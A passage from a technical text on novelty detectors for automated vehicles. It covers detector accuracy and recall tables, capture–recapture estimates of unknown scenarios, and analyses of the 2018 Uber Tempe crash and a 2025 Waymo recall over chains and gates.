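| Network and training | Accuracy | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, OpenMax | Caught, softmax | Caught, OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, plain | 86.1% | 0.805 | 0.808 | 21% | 0% |
| VGG16, altered images | 91.2% | 0.845 | 0.853 | 27% | 35% |
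| VGG16, altered images and changing rate | 92.0% | 0.814 | 0.840 | 0% | 33% |
| DenseNet, plain | 89.8% | 0.824 | 0.833 | 26% | 41% |
| DenseNet, altered images | 93.1% | 0.848 | 0.856 | 31% | 39% |
| DenseNet, altered images and changing rate | 94.6% | 0.875 | 0.860 | 42% | 0% |

Across all the saved versions, AUROC rose almost linearly with accuracy, much as Vaze and colleagues found across different networks, so a developer who improves the classifier tends to improve the detector too. The share of outliers caught at a fixed false-alarm rate followed accuracy much less closely. On the most accurate DenseNet, OpenMax had an AUROC of 0.860 but caught no outliers at that rate, probably because more than 5% of the familiar images shared the highest possible score. A safety case that reported only AUROC would hide this failure.

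Henriksson and colleagues also found that the share of missed outliers rose among the most accurate versions. They attribute this partly to overfitting, in which a network adapts so closely to its training images that it becomes overconfident on others. Part of the rise may be an artefact, since Tiny ImageNet contains some of the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10. They tuned OpenMax on only one version of the network, trying 1,000 combinations of settings, and reused the resulting settings for the rest. A team that retunes after each retraining should get steadier results.

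The study used small photographs and two old scores, so its figures do not carry over to a vehicle. Even so, retraining a vehicle's network probably invalidates the miss rate in its safety case, as well as any calibrated threshold. Henriksson and colleagues wrote that more research was needed before the verification steps of the SOTIF process could proceed with such monitors.

### What an absence of alarms proves

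The argument that few unknowns remain depends on the detector's recall, the share of unknown scenarios that it flags. If it has flagged F scenarios and its recall is r, it has missed about F(1 − r)/r. The table applies this to a fleet in which the detector has flagged 40 new scenarios. The last column instead assumes that the detector has raised no alarm in 100,000 hours, and gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of unknown scenarios, 3/(r × 100,000) per hour.

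| Recall | Missed, if 40 were flagged | Highest plausible rate after no alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 | 3.3 per 100,000 hours |
| 40% | 60 | 7.5 per 100,000 hours |
| 10% | 360 | 30 per 100,000 hours |
| 0% | Any number | No limit |

The developer sees the same 40 scenarios, or the same empty log, in every row. The rows differ in recall, which has to be measured in a test, and a test can include only outliers that somebody has already thought of or recorded. SMIRK's detector had a recall of 100% on cubes and pyramids. Rozumnyi and colleagues found no combination of network and score that caught more than 49% of images that closely resemble known classes, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Neither figure shows how well a detector would recognise the scenarios in area 3.

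Repeated encounters make up for a detector's misses only when the misses happen by chance, for instance because the light varies. If a detector flags 40% of encounters with a scenario, independently each time, the chance that it misses ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But if the network cannot distinguish a scenario's features from familiar ones, as with the dogs that a network mapped to the same features as cats, the detector misses every encounter. The falling curve of 25, 10, 4 and 1 new kinds would look the same whether the detector had found nearly every kind there is or only nearly every kind that it can detect.

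Even a detector with perfect recall would not give the size of area 3, because it would also flag the harmless unknown scenarios in area 4. Hodge and colleagues add that a detector that is correct 99% of the time may still leave serious hazards in the remaining 1%.

An independent second method of finding scenarios gives a partial check on recall. For example, if reviewers of hard-braking events find 30 new scenarios in the same recordings, and 12 of them are among the 40 the detector found, the detector's recall on the reviewers' scenarios is 40%. That suggests there are about 100 scenarios in all. The two methods together have found 58, so about 42 remain to be found. Software engineers call this capture–recapture, and Borg and colleagues used it to estimate how much work remained after several people had inspected SMIRK's requirements.

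The estimate depends on the assumption that the methods are independent. If both tend to find the conspicuous scenarios, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. With an overlap of 24 instead of 12, the estimated total falls to 50, and only four scenarios appear to remain undetected. The estimate also leaves out scenarios that neither method can detect. The technique is still worth using, because it measures recall on scenarios that nobody chose for a test, and low recall is a clear warning.

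Alarms are stronger evidence than their absence. A single flagged scenario in which the car behaved hazardously disproves a claim that no such scenarios exist. A log with no alarms supports that claim only as far as the developer can justify the detector's recall, and only for the stated conditions and number of hours.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to a 2019 US National Transportation Safety Board report, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 44 mph, the car would travel roughly 110 m in that time.

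The system then repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, as "other" or as a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not consider pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. After each change, it predicted her path without using her earlier positions. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a one-second delay, which Uber had added out of concern about false alarms, postponed any response. The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at a phone.

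The developers' analysis did not include this hazardous scenario, so it fits area 3, even though people cross roads away from crosswalks every day. "Unknown" in ISO 21448 is relative to what the developer has analysed, whereas "novel" is relative to the training data. Ordinary hazard analysis could have identified this scenario without a detector, and the Board listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the factors that contributed to the crash.

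A novelty detector might well have raised an alarm. The system did not assign Herzberg to any class for long, so a novelty score based on class probabilities could have been high, although darkness may have affected the camera image in other ways. A check for consistency over time would have had a stronger signal, because the class had already changed several times by 2.5 seconds before the impact. Braking at 5 m/s² from the car's speed takes about 39 m, so an alarm that triggered the brakes at least two seconds before the impact would have stopped the car in time.

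The difficulty is deciding how the system should respond to an alarm. Developers who delayed braking to avoid false alarms would probably have delayed the response to a novelty detector too. Handing control to the human, as SMIRK does, would have relied on an operator who was not watching the road. Using the detector to search earlier test drives would have been more promising. Engineers could have looked for objects whose class kept changing, which might have exposed the weakness before anyone was hurt.

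### Chains and gates

A more recent case involved chains, gates and similar barriers, which are much harder to see. In May 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator, for the software on about 1,200 cars. The cars could hit these barriers, and several had done so at low speed. Waymo had already distributed a correction.

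A novelty score for the whole image would probably have missed a chain across a driveway, because the rest of the scene is ordinary. In an image from a camera with 2,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, a chain 5 cm thick is only about five pixels high at 20 m. A monitor that scores each pixel has a better chance of detecting the chain, even if the object detector draws no box around it, but it would have to distinguish the chain from thousands of harmless thin lines such as cables, kerbs and shadows. Laser measurements would help if enough points fell on the chain.

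Collisions revealed the scenario, which is the most harmful way to move it out of area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios). A developer can now photograph chains and gates, measure how many a detector flags, and cite the result when arguing that the known hazard is under control. The measurement would not cover other thin obstacles, such as a cable fallen across a lane.
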